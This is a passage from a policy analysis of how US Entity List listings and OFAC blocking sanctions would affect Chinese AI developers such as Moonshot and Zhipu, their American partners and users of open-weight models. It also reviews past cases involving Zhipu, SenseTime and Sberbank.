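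If OFAC instead blocked the Beijing parent, the Singapore company would be blocked at once, because the parent owns more than half of it. An American bank handling the next rent payment would have to freeze the money. The operator could ask to be paid in ringgit through a Malaysian bank, but it would also have to keep its American staff and contractors away from the account. If the operator were an American company, it would have to cut off access to all 2,000 chips unless OFAC allowed time to wind down the contract.

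## What would each penalty do to its US partners, investors and users?

If the End-User Review Committee put an AI developer on the Entity List, most of its American partners could legally keep working with it, as long as they sent it no restricted goods, software or technology. Blocking the developer would end almost all of that business. Under either penalty, Americans could probably keep running open-weight models they had already downloaded.

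### Hosts, app stores and payment companies

On September 21, 2026, Amazon began offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 model through Bedrock, a service that gives businesses access to models from many developers. Moonshot gets a share of the revenue based on usage, according to *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article doesn't give the percentage. In August, Moonshot was asking Amazon, Microsoft and Google for up to 30 percent, as China Economic Review (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing*.

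An Entity List entry would probably leave Moonshot's deal with Amazon intact. Moonshot supplies the model and Amazon pays Moonshot, and the export rules do not restrict payments. But if the entry covered everything subject to the EAR, Amazon would need a BIS license to give Moonshot unpublished software, such as code that made K3 run faster on Amazon's chips.

Blocking would stop the deal, because Moonshot has an interest in both the contract and its share of the revenue. Amazon might not avoid this problem by canceling the contract and offering the public weights instead. Moonshot had outlined similar revenue terms for major customers that use the weights, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report that China Economic Review summarized. Amazon could then owe Moonshot money under a copyright license but be barred by sanctions law from paying it.

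Losing cloud hosting would matter to users because most companies would struggle to run K3 themselves, according to analysts cited in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips.

Companies that distribute weights online, such as the American company Hugging Face, could keep hosting a developer on the Entity List, because storing its files is a service, which the list doesn't restrict. If OFAC blocked the developer, even giving it a free account could be illegal. The site might still be able to carry copies that other people had posted.

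GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for sharing code, faced this problem in August 2022, when OFAC blocked the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash. GitHub took down the service's code and suspended some of its developers' accounts. The next month OFAC said that Americans could copy the code and post it online, but still could not make transactions through Tornado Cash. GitHub then restored the code in read-only form. OFAC could easily take the same approach to model weights, although they are not source code.

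App stores could also continue to offer the app of a developer on the Entity List. Blocking would require Apple and Google to end their agreements with the developer, and they would probably remove its app. Apple removed the Russian bank Sberbank's app in April 2022, after OFAC blocked the bank. Users might challenge the removal of an AI app under the exemption for information, as TikTok's users did.

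A developer on the Entity List could still collect subscription fees by credit card. Blocking the developer would end card payments from Americans, and probably from many subscribers in other countries, because Visa and Mastercard are American companies.

### Shareholders, researchers and data suppliers

Americans may buy, hold and sell shares in a company on the Entity List, unless another rule prohibits it. If OFAC blocked the company, its American shareholders could not sell their shares or collect dividends without permission.

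OFAC can give American investors time to sell. When it blocked the Russian aluminum company Rusal in April 2018, it issued a general license that let Americans sell their shares to foreigners. But Rusal's shares in Hong Kong still lost about half their value on the next trading day. American shareholders in MiniMax, which also trades in Hong Kong, could face a similar fall. Moonshot is preparing to go public, and blocking it would prevent American banks from handling the sale of its shares.

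Joint research intended for publication could mostly continue under an Entity List entry. American researchers could read a listed laboratory's papers and write new ones with its staff, but they might need a license to share unpublished code. Under blocking, they could still read and cite the laboratory's papers, but writing new ones with its staff would be riskier because OFAC has generally limited the information exemption to works that already exist.

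American companies also sell Chinese laboratories training data, such as expert-written answers and human ratings of a model's replies. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (November 20, 2026), cites a Forbes report that these sales bring in about $500 million a year. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees did not confirm the figure.

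An Entity List entry might stop only some of these sales. A supplier could need a license to send unpublished computer programs, which are software, but a set of rated essays might contain no software or technology that the export rules cover. Blocking would stop far more sales, especially of custom work. A supplier could argue that a finished dataset is exempt information, but that argument would be much weaker if a blocked laboratory ordered new examples and the supplier paid programmers to write them.

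### How widely American businesses use Chinese models

The joint report is useful mainly for its account of three companies. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb and Anysphere starting in April 2026, and from the food delivery company DoorDash in July. They also reviewed written responses and internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, and held closed-door discussions with agencies, companies and academics.

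Bot Mutiny and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describe what the committees found:

| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot base model | Composer 2, the main model that Anysphere developed for its coding tool, Cursor |
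| DoorDash | 25 model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 | Various internal systems |

These details came largely from the companies themselves, so they are probably reliable. But the committees called the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive," and three technology companies cannot represent all American business. DoorDash's $5,000 threshold is also low for a large company, so the company may make little use of some of its 25 model families.

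The committees reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year from the leading website for open models. That shows strong interest in the models, but not who uses them or for what. An engineer who never puts a model into a product might download it more times than a company that uses it to serve millions of customers.

Usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many different models, avoid part of that problem. Its three most popular models in October 2026, measured by tokens, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. But OpenRouter's customers are not all American, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. None of these figures measures the share of American businesses that use Chinese models.

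Chinese models are popular partly because of their low cost. TechCentral.ie reports that the chief executive of Lindy, an AI startup, moved all the company's traffic to DeepSeek to save money, and that Coinbase and Shopify also use Chinese open-weight models. Companies that had to switch to an American open-weight model might also lose some quality, because the highest-ranked one came tenth in the ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

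### What users of open-weight models could still do

Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, which let developers in the United States and elsewhere "use, copy, modify and distribute" the model (Feng 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A penalty's effect on these users would depend on how much they still dealt with Moonshot.

| Activity | Developer on the Entity List | Developer under blocking sanctions |
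|---|---|---|
| Downloading published weights | Legal | Probably legal, but unsettled |
| Running a copy already downloaded | Legal | Probably legal, with less doubt than a new download |
| Paying the developer for access, support or commercial rights | Generally legal | Illegal without an OFAC license |
| Sending the developer data or improvements | May need a BIS license if the material is unpublished software or technology | Generally illegal without an OFAC license, unless the information exemption applies |

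The Entity List restricts what people send to a company, so it doesn't stop an American from downloading the company's model weights. Whether blocking would prohibit the download would depend on the information exemption and on whether the developer still has a property interest in the published weights. Downloading another user's copy would involve less contact with the developer than downloading from the developer's own site.

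A company that has a model's weights can run the model without sending the developer anything. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese model developer and had no commercial agreement with one. If OFAC blocked Alibaba, there would therefore be no payments from Airbnb to freeze, and Airbnb could probably keep running Qwen on its American servers. The main legal doubt is whether the copyright license gives Alibaba an interest in Airbnb's copy.

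A ban on private use would also be hard to enforce. Fortune (2026) points out that people can run downloaded models on their own computers or cloud networks, beyond the control of developers or governments.

An Entity List entry would not generally prevent an American company from paying the developer for access to a model or advice on how to use it, but blocking sanctions would. This difference will matter more if developers start charging for models whose weights they publish. According to the joint report, new licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

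**Sending data or improvements.** Suppose an American company makes a listed developer's model better at accounting. It could publish the improved weights, since the export rules mostly don't cover published software, but it might need a BIS license to send them privately to the developer. Under blocking sanctions, working with the developer on the improvement would probably be illegal, though the company could still improve its own copy.

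A Justice Department regulation issued under IEEPA already restricts some transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, whether or not the recipient is under a penalty. Alston & Bird, a law firm, suggests that companies using DeepSeek's service document why their use is not "data brokerage" under that regulation. Running DeepSeek's weights on American servers largely avoids the problem because customer data need not go to DeepSeek.

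Users may not know that a penalty could affect them. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the model's connection to Moonshot became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A bank whose programmers used Cursor could have relied on Moonshot's work without knowing it.

If the committee added Moonshot to the Entity List, Anysphere could keep selling Composer 2 but might need a license to send Moonshot unpublished training code. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, Anysphere could probably still run the model it had, but it would have to stop any payments to Moonshot, direct or through another company. It would also have to decide whether to build its next model on newer Moonshot weights. That would be a bigger legal risk than keeping the old ones, and the terms of a future release might require payment.

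### Screening costs and time to adjust

Industry groups have complained that the House bill would impose compliance costs, especially on cloud companies. Just Security supports sanctions but considers the concern legitimate. It expects an Entity List entry to mean more screening for cloud providers, model platforms and companies that resell access to models.

Checking a customer's name against the list is easy, but BIS also treats a similar name or a shared address as a warning sign that calls for further investigation. For example, it would treat "Suite 3, 4/F" and "Room 03, 4th Floor" in the same Hong Kong building as a match. A cloud company with thousands of customers may have to investigate many innocent ones to find a single listed buyer.

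In its guidance on purchases, the Bureau of Industry and Security also advises American companies that buy from a listed developer to check whether any American goods on offer reached the seller legally. This would matter if a listed laboratory tried to sell its old Nvidia servers.

Blocking would add ownership checks under OFAC's 50 percent rule and require companies to look for prohibited services and payments as well as exports. According to Just Security, blocking would also raise "hard questions" for American companies whose products use Chinese open-weight models under permissive licenses.

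The license policies and wind-down periods that Just Security proposes would help with contracts that companies could end in an orderly way. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The three-month wind-down period that OFAC allowed in its October 2026 intellectual property sanctions would be too short for that model, if DoorDash had to replace it at all.

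A wind-down period would do less to reduce screening costs, because cloud companies would have to keep checking new customers after it ended. OFAC could help more by issuing a general license stating that Americans may download and run a blocked developer's published weights, as long as they do not pay or work with the developer. Thousands of users would then know that this is legal without each having to hire a sanctions lawyer.

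### Leaving when the law does not require it

Partners often have practical reasons to drop a listed company even when the law allows them to keep working with it. BIS attaches a "Red Flag" to every transaction with such a company, and it refers banks to government guidance on spotting payments for illegal exports. A bank with little to gain from the company's account may prefer to close it.

This caution has even extended to peer review. After BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an American professional society, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

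The American design software company Figma cut off DJI, the Chinese drone maker, in March 2022. Figma told DJI that US law required this because DJI was on US sanctions lists. DJI was then on the Entity List and a separate list that barred Americans from buying its shares, but neither list generally prohibited selling it online services. Figma may have worried that its downloadable app counted as a software export.

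Blocking can affect foreign banks in the same way. In February 2025, OFAC blocked Karim Khan, the British prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Khan then lost access to bank accounts in Britain, although Britain had not sanctioned him and US law does not generally govern a British bank's business in pounds. The bank may have feared losing access to dollars. A Chinese developer with an account in London or Singapore could have the same trouble.

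Congress and the administration may add to the pressure on US users of Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals to keep these models out of government work. A House bill would bar federal agencies from buying software built on restricted models, and a Senate provision for the Defense Department would cover models derived from Chinese ones. Zhou expects such measures to discourage use by government contractors and regulated industries. According to The Jerusalem Post, the administration is also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without banning it.

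Penalties and accusations don't drive away every US user or partner, though. The joint House report acknowledges that DJI's drones had become a staple across American industries by late 2025, five years after BIS listed the company. In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model from Zhipu, which is also on the Entity List, to respond to a break-in of its systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Amazon made its deal with Moonshot two months after the White House publicly accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

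*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to keep choosing the cheaper option despite security concerns. That seems likely for models that save a company money every day. Airbnb would have to replace the model used in 80,000 conversations a day, which is a bigger change than giving up one customer, as Figma did when it dropped DJI.

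## What happened to AI developers already under these penalties?

The Chinese companies Zhipu and SenseTime kept releasing models after BIS put them on the Entity List, and the Russian bank Sberbank released its main AI models after OFAC blocked it. The penalties caused some losses, but their effects are hard to separate from those of country-wide export controls and state support.

The US government did not penalize any of the three for distillation:

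| Developer | Penalty | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Entity List (one subsidiary) | October 2019 | Role in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities |
| SenseTime | Ban on Americans buying its shares | December 2021 | Surveillance technology |
| Sberbank | Blocking sanctions | April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| Zhipu | Entity List | January 2025 | Help with China's military modernization |

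### Zhipu's growth on the Entity List

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM family of open-weight models. It is the closest precedent for how the House bill might affect a company such as Moonshot, because it is also a young Chinese company whose main business is language models.

BIS added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List on January 16, 2025. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that they advance China's military modernization through "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research," but gave no examples. Suppliers need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The entry has no footnote extending the license requirement to more foreign-made goods.

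Zhipu responded that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would "not significantly affect its business," according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. A company would say this after being listed even if it expected serious harm. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would probably damage business confidence and Zhipu's work with foreign partners.

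Zhipu's sales have since grown quickly:

| Period | Revenue (yuan) | Net loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 312 million | 2.96 billion |
| 2025 | 724 million | 4.72 billion |
| First half of 2026 | 954 million | 2.07 billion |

Zhipu's sales in Southeast Asia of models installed on customers' own computers rose from about 1 million yuan in all of 2024 to 18 million in the first half of 2025. These amounts are small, and Zhipu might have sold more without the listing, but the increase doesn't suggest that the listing scared off foreign buyers.

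Most of the later growth came from customers who pay to use GLM models over the internet. Revenue from that business was 825 million yuan in the first half of 2026, up from 29 million a year earlier, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Zhipu is still small by American standards. Its half-year revenue was about $142 million, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion by the end of July, as Mo and Baptista (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

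Being on the Entity List did not stop Zhipu from raising money either. By the end of March 2025, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had agreed to invest roughly 1.8 billion yuan, nearly six times the company's 2024 revenue. In January 2026, Zhipu became the first developer of large language models to list its shares in Hong Kong. It sold HK$4.35 billion ($560 million) of shares at a valuation of about $6.6 billion, according to Qi's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale*.

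In June, after the release of GLM-5.2, Zhipu's market value briefly exceeded HK$1 trillion, nearly 20 times its valuation at the share sale. By the end of August, it had fallen by almost half. The swings seem to have had more to do with excitement about AI than with the Entity List, since the restrictions on Zhipu did not change during that time.

Zhipu also kept improving its models. It released six versions of its main model, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3, in about 11 months. According to the November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. The report also cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable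 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview from five months earlier.

### How Zhipu replaced American chips

Zhipu has made more visible progress replacing American chips for inference (running finished models for users) than for training. It says it runs models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips and cut the cost of producing each token by 80 percent in the first half of 2026. GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model released in August, was its first to serve very heavy traffic entirely on Chinese chips.

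Switching to Chinese chips took a lot of engineering. Zhipu acknowledges that the chips' memory is limited and slow to access, which makes it hard to process very long documents or large bodies of code. Its engineers rewrote much of the software that runs the model and tripled its speed on the same chips. Zhipu now says that, for programming work, Chinese chips offer about as much performance for the money as mainstream imported ones. This is the company's own comparison, and it covers running models, not training them.

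Zhipu is also trying to train on Chinese chips. In January 2026 it released an image model, GLM-Image, that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. In July it finished a data center that uses only Chinese chips and is meant partly for training, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). The site is designed to draw a gigawatt of power, as much as about 750,000 homes, but only part of it was operating. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* traces the story to one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg.

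Zhipu is still short of computing power. The company has considered designing its own chip because of rising demand and US export controls, according to three people cited in Liu and Osawa's *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*.

The listing gave Zhipu a strong reason to switch to Chinese chips, since it could no longer expect to buy even the weaker Nvidia chips that other Chinese companies could get. But unlisted companies were switching too. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) describes this as a general trend. Beijing has also pushed companies to switch and subsidized the energy bills of data centers that use Chinese chips, according to *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a commentary from MERICS, a German research institute on China. Zhipu would probably have switched without the listing, though perhaps later.

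### The delays of November 2026

On November 26, 2026, Reuters cited unnamed people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot who said both companies were having trouble keeping to their release schedules. The two companies make a useful comparison because Zhipu has been on the Entity List for almost two years, while there is no public sign that BIS has listed Moonshot.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. According to a report in The Business Times, one person attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective defenses against distillation, and said the new US limits on rented computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size.

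Moonshot has similar problems. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's defenses had slowed Moonshot's work, and it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. In the worst case, where it loses all access to computing abroad, it expects that gap to grow to a year or more, which would delay its next model, Kimi K4, until around mid-2027. The November rule requires licenses for large rentals but does not ban them, and Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

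| | Zhipu | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| On the Entity List? | Since January 2025 | No listing known |
| Already slowed by | Defenses against distillation, in part | Defenses against distillation |
| Further delay expected from | Limits on rented computing | Limits on rented computing |
| Next major model | GLM-5.5, early 2027 or later | Kimi K4, around mid-2027 if it loses all computing abroad |

Neither account of the Reuters report mentions the Entity List as a cause. The two causes the report names affect Chinese developers whether or not BIS has listed them. By late November, only the defenses had clearly slowed anyone, because the rental rule was a week old.

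Moonshot seems more exposed to the new rule than Zhipu, because it trains its models on computing power it rents abroad, while Zhipu has its own data center with Chinese chips. The Entity List may have helped Zhipu by forcing it to prepare earlier. But if limits on foreign computing could delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu presumably still depended on rented American chips for some of its work. Two years on the Entity List had not ended that dependence, probably because the list never clearly covered rentals.

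### SenseTime's delayed share sale

SenseTime, which became known for facial recognition, has been under US restrictions for much longer. In October 2019, BIS listed its subsidiary Beijing SenseTime along with other Chinese surveillance companies and public security agencies, citing the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime denied wrongdoing and later told investors that the restrictions did not apply to legally separate companies in the group. BIS tried to close that gap with the Affiliates Rule in 2025.

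A second penalty had a more visible effect. On December 10, 2021, the Treasury barred Americans from buying SenseTime's shares. The company was due to price its initial share sale in Hong Kong that day and hoped to raise up to $767 million. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and started again ten days later. It raised about $740 million, and its shares began trading on December 30 instead of December 17.

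The ban therefore delayed the sale by 13 days and barely reduced the amount raised. But SenseTime had to rely heavily on a few large investors, many backed by the Chinese state, for $512 million, or more than two-thirds of the total. A company without such backers might have had to cancel. It's impossible to know what price SenseTime could have gotten if American funds had been allowed to bid.

SenseTime's revenue did not follow the timing of the penalties very closely:

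| Year | Revenue (yuan) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.03 billion | +63% |
| 2020 | 3.45 billion | +14% |
| 2021 | 4.70 billion | +36% |
| 2022 | 3.81 billion | −19% |
| 2023 | 3.41 billion | −11% |
| 2024 | 3.77 billion | +11% |

The drop in 2022 came three years after SenseTime was added to the Entity List. It followed right after the ban on buying the company's shares, but that ban did not stop anyone from buying its products. The main cause was probably that Chinese cities, short of money during the pandemic, bought fewer of its surveillance and traffic systems.

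SenseTime then moved into generative AI, which is now its largest business. In the first half of 2026 it made a profit of 617 million yuan, compared with a loss of 1.49 billion a year earlier, and revenue rose 23 percent to 2.91 billion, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Some of the profit probably came from investments or other gains outside its main business, since its gross profit of 1.2 billion yuan was well below what it usually spends on research in six months.

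The effect on SenseTime's research is harder to judge. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had a research partnership with SenseTime, said in 2019 that it would review its ties with newly listed organizations. But SenseTime kept publishing research and launched its SenseNova language models in April 2023. It reported about 27,000 AI chips at the time and 45,000 by the end of the year.

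SenseTime may have bought some of those chips before the country-wide controls of October 2022, or through subsidiaries that BIS had not listed. Citing senior employees, the Financial Times reported in March 2023 that the company had used intermediaries to get restricted American parts. SenseTime said it followed the relevant laws. Listing one subsidiary did not prevent the group from building up a large supply of chips.

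### Sberbank under a complete block

Sberbank is Russia's largest bank, and the state owns just over half of it. It is also one of the country's two leading AI developers, along with the internet company Yandex. OFAC restricted Sberbank's dealings with American banks in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and blocked it completely on April 6.

Sberbank's profit fell by more than three-quarters in 2022, to about 270 billion rubles, then recovered to a record of about 1.5 trillion rubles in 2023. The war, European sanctions and a deep shock to the Russian economy all contributed to the fall, so US blocking sanctions cannot explain all of it. Sberbank could recover because most of its customers are in Russia and pay in rubles. A Chinese developer with mainly Chinese customers would have similar protection, but a developer that sells to programmers around the world would have much less.

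Sberbank had serious trouble getting chips. Before the war, it built two supercomputers with Nvidia chips. The second opened in late 2021 and had more than 700 A100s. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022 and left the country later that year. In 2023, Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said AI chips were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace.

The shortage was mainly due to sweeping US export controls and Nvidia's departure from Russia, rather than blocking. The United States imposed the controls in February 2022, before it blocked Sberbank, and Nvidia's departure affected every Russian customer. Yandex faced the same problem that year even though OFAC had not blocked it.

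Some advanced chips still reach Russia. In 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing trade records, that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russian buyers in five months. Such servers hold up to eight AI chips each, so the shipments could have included nearly 9,000 chips. Bloomberg did not establish who ended up using the servers or link them to Sberbank.

Sberbank also looked for new partners in China. In December 2024, President Vladimir Putin told the government and the bank to work with China on AI. In February 2025, a Sberbank executive told Reuters that the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists.

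Sberbank has continued to build models. It introduced its chatbot, GigaChat, in April 2023, a year after the blocking sanctions. In November 2025 it published the weights of GigaChat Ultra, a model with about 700 billion parameters. Its design closely follows DeepSeek's V3, though Sberbank said it trained the model from scratch. DeepSeek's design was free for anyone to use, so Sberbank needed no contract or payment that a bank could block.

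Sberbank's developers posted those weights on Hugging Face, and OFAC has not publicly penalized the site for hosting them. This suggests that blocking a developer may not remove its open-weight models from American websites, though it doesn't prove that the hosting is legal.

### How much was due to the penalties?

The clearest effects followed a penalty immediately and did not affect similar companies. Examples are SenseTime's 13-day delay and Apple's removal of Sberbank's app within days of the block.

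Zhipu also lost access to Nvidia's H20 chip, though the size of this loss is unknown. Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell in China under the country-wide rules. From January to April 2025, unlisted Chinese companies could buy it without a license, while Zhipu's suppliers needed one that BIS would probably refuse. In April the government started requiring a license for all sales of the H20 to China. It began granting some licenses that summer, but applications to supply Zhipu still faced a presumption of denial. Zhipu may therefore have had fewer or worse chips than its competitors for at least part of 2025.

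That disadvantage did not obviously slow its sales. MiniMax, which was not on the list, also sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the two companies had these results for the first half of the year:

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in revenue from a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Change in adjusted net loss | Up 12% | More than doubled |

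This comparison is rough because MiniMax earns much of its money from consumer apps, while Zhipu sells mainly to programmers and businesses. Their revenue could have grown at different rates for reasons unrelated to the Entity List.

Comparing many companies would be better, and economists have done so for American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, matched Chinese companies under US export restrictions with records of their suppliers. It then compared their American suppliers with similar American companies, before and after the restrictions.

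The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the government had not restricted. Their share prices fell about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. The paper found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business by moving production home or to friendly countries.

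This is good evidence that restrictions cut Chinese companies off from American suppliers, and that suppliers go further than the law requires. But the study measures harm to the American sellers, so it doesn't show whether a Chinese company that lost a supplier suffered badly or found a Chinese replacement within a month. The sample also covers many industries, and a maker of telecom equipment buys far more American parts than a company that mostly writes software.

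The effect of listing on the listed companies themselves is hard to study because the government does not choose them at random. It listed Zhipu partly because Zhipu's research was advanced, and an advanced company is likely to grow faster than its rivals anyway. Even if Zhipu outperforms the average Chinese AI company after being listed, the listing may still have slowed its growth.

State support also makes the harm harder to see. The House committees say leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Zhipu had such help within weeks of its listing, SenseTime had it when the Treasury disrupted its share sale, and the Russian state owns most of Sberbank. It is unclear how much of that support was a response to the penalties, since China and Russia were already investing in AI.

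The same penalty could hurt a startup in a country such as France or Brazil much more than it has hurt Zhipu. The startup could not count on a government to replace its lost investors, and it might not have a large domestic chip industry to supply it.

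## Has the government used either penalty against a company accused of copying?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the US government has put any developer on the Entity List, or blocked its property, for distilling an American model. The closest case is Moonshot, which the White House publicly accused in July. The government has since penalized other Asian companies over chips and trade secrets. The House bill is still not law.

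### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and the model quickly drew attention for its coding and reasoning. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who issued the NSTM-4 memorandum in April, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model at the time.

Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios did not present evidence that K3 had learned from Fable's answers. AI researchers disagreed about whether the two models' release dates made this possible. Even if Fable came out too late for K3's pre-training, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in post-training, to improve a model that was already nearly finished. In that case the accusation would be true, but Fable would account for only part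 of K3's ability.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of breaking export rules. He wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to Chinese companies.

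The claim about acquiring servers is the more serious of the two, because renting GB300s from a Thai company was probably still legal in July.

That claim would also give BIS a more familiar reason to list Moonshot. The regulation's examples of grounds for a listing include conduct that risks violating the export rules, but not distillation. BIS could therefore list Moonshot over the servers without deciding whether distillation threatens national security.

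Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table," without committing the administration to either penalty.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and said that distillation is common in both countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Huang had a commercial interest in that position because Nvidia earns money when companies run Chinese models on its chips. His argument also doesn't help establish whether Moonshot had the servers.

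### The September advisory

In early September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory about Chinese efforts to distill American models. They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted," according to Kelley (2026) in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

An advisory warns potential victims and has no legal effect on the companies it describes. This one still strengthened the public case against Chinese developers somewhat, because the NSA and the FBI can gather evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot.

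The November joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China drew on the advisory but went further. It said "federal investigations" had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have seen evidence for this that is not public.

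By mid-October, almost three months after Kratsios's post, BIS had still not listed Moonshot.

### Whom the government did penalize

The government used both penalties against other companies that fall. On October 19, OFAC blocked five Chinese entities over the theft of Google's trade secrets. This is the nearest precedent for sanctioning a company for distillation, since the victim was an American AI developer. But the government could punish trade secret theft without deciding whether distillation counts as theft.

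In late November, BIS added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), six are affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One of the six, Speedmatrix, reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Malaysia.

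BIS's reason was a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. BIS can therefore list a company over the risk of diversion without asserting that it happened. The terms are nonetheless strict, because suppliers need a license for everything subject to the EAR and BIS will presume that it should refuse.

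One of the seven companies is in Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had used GB300s. The shared location alone is not evidence that the company supplied Moonshot.

The Megaspeed case also shows how long a listing can take:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US authorities open an investigation into whether Megaspeed sent restricted Nvidia chips to China |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
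| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list |
| November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and the other companies to the Entity List |

The listing came about 17 months after Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. If BIS worked at the same pace on Moonshot, nobody should have expected a listing by December, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the government has decided against it.

### Why has the government held back?

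The best evidence is about DeepSeek. Stan (June 2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

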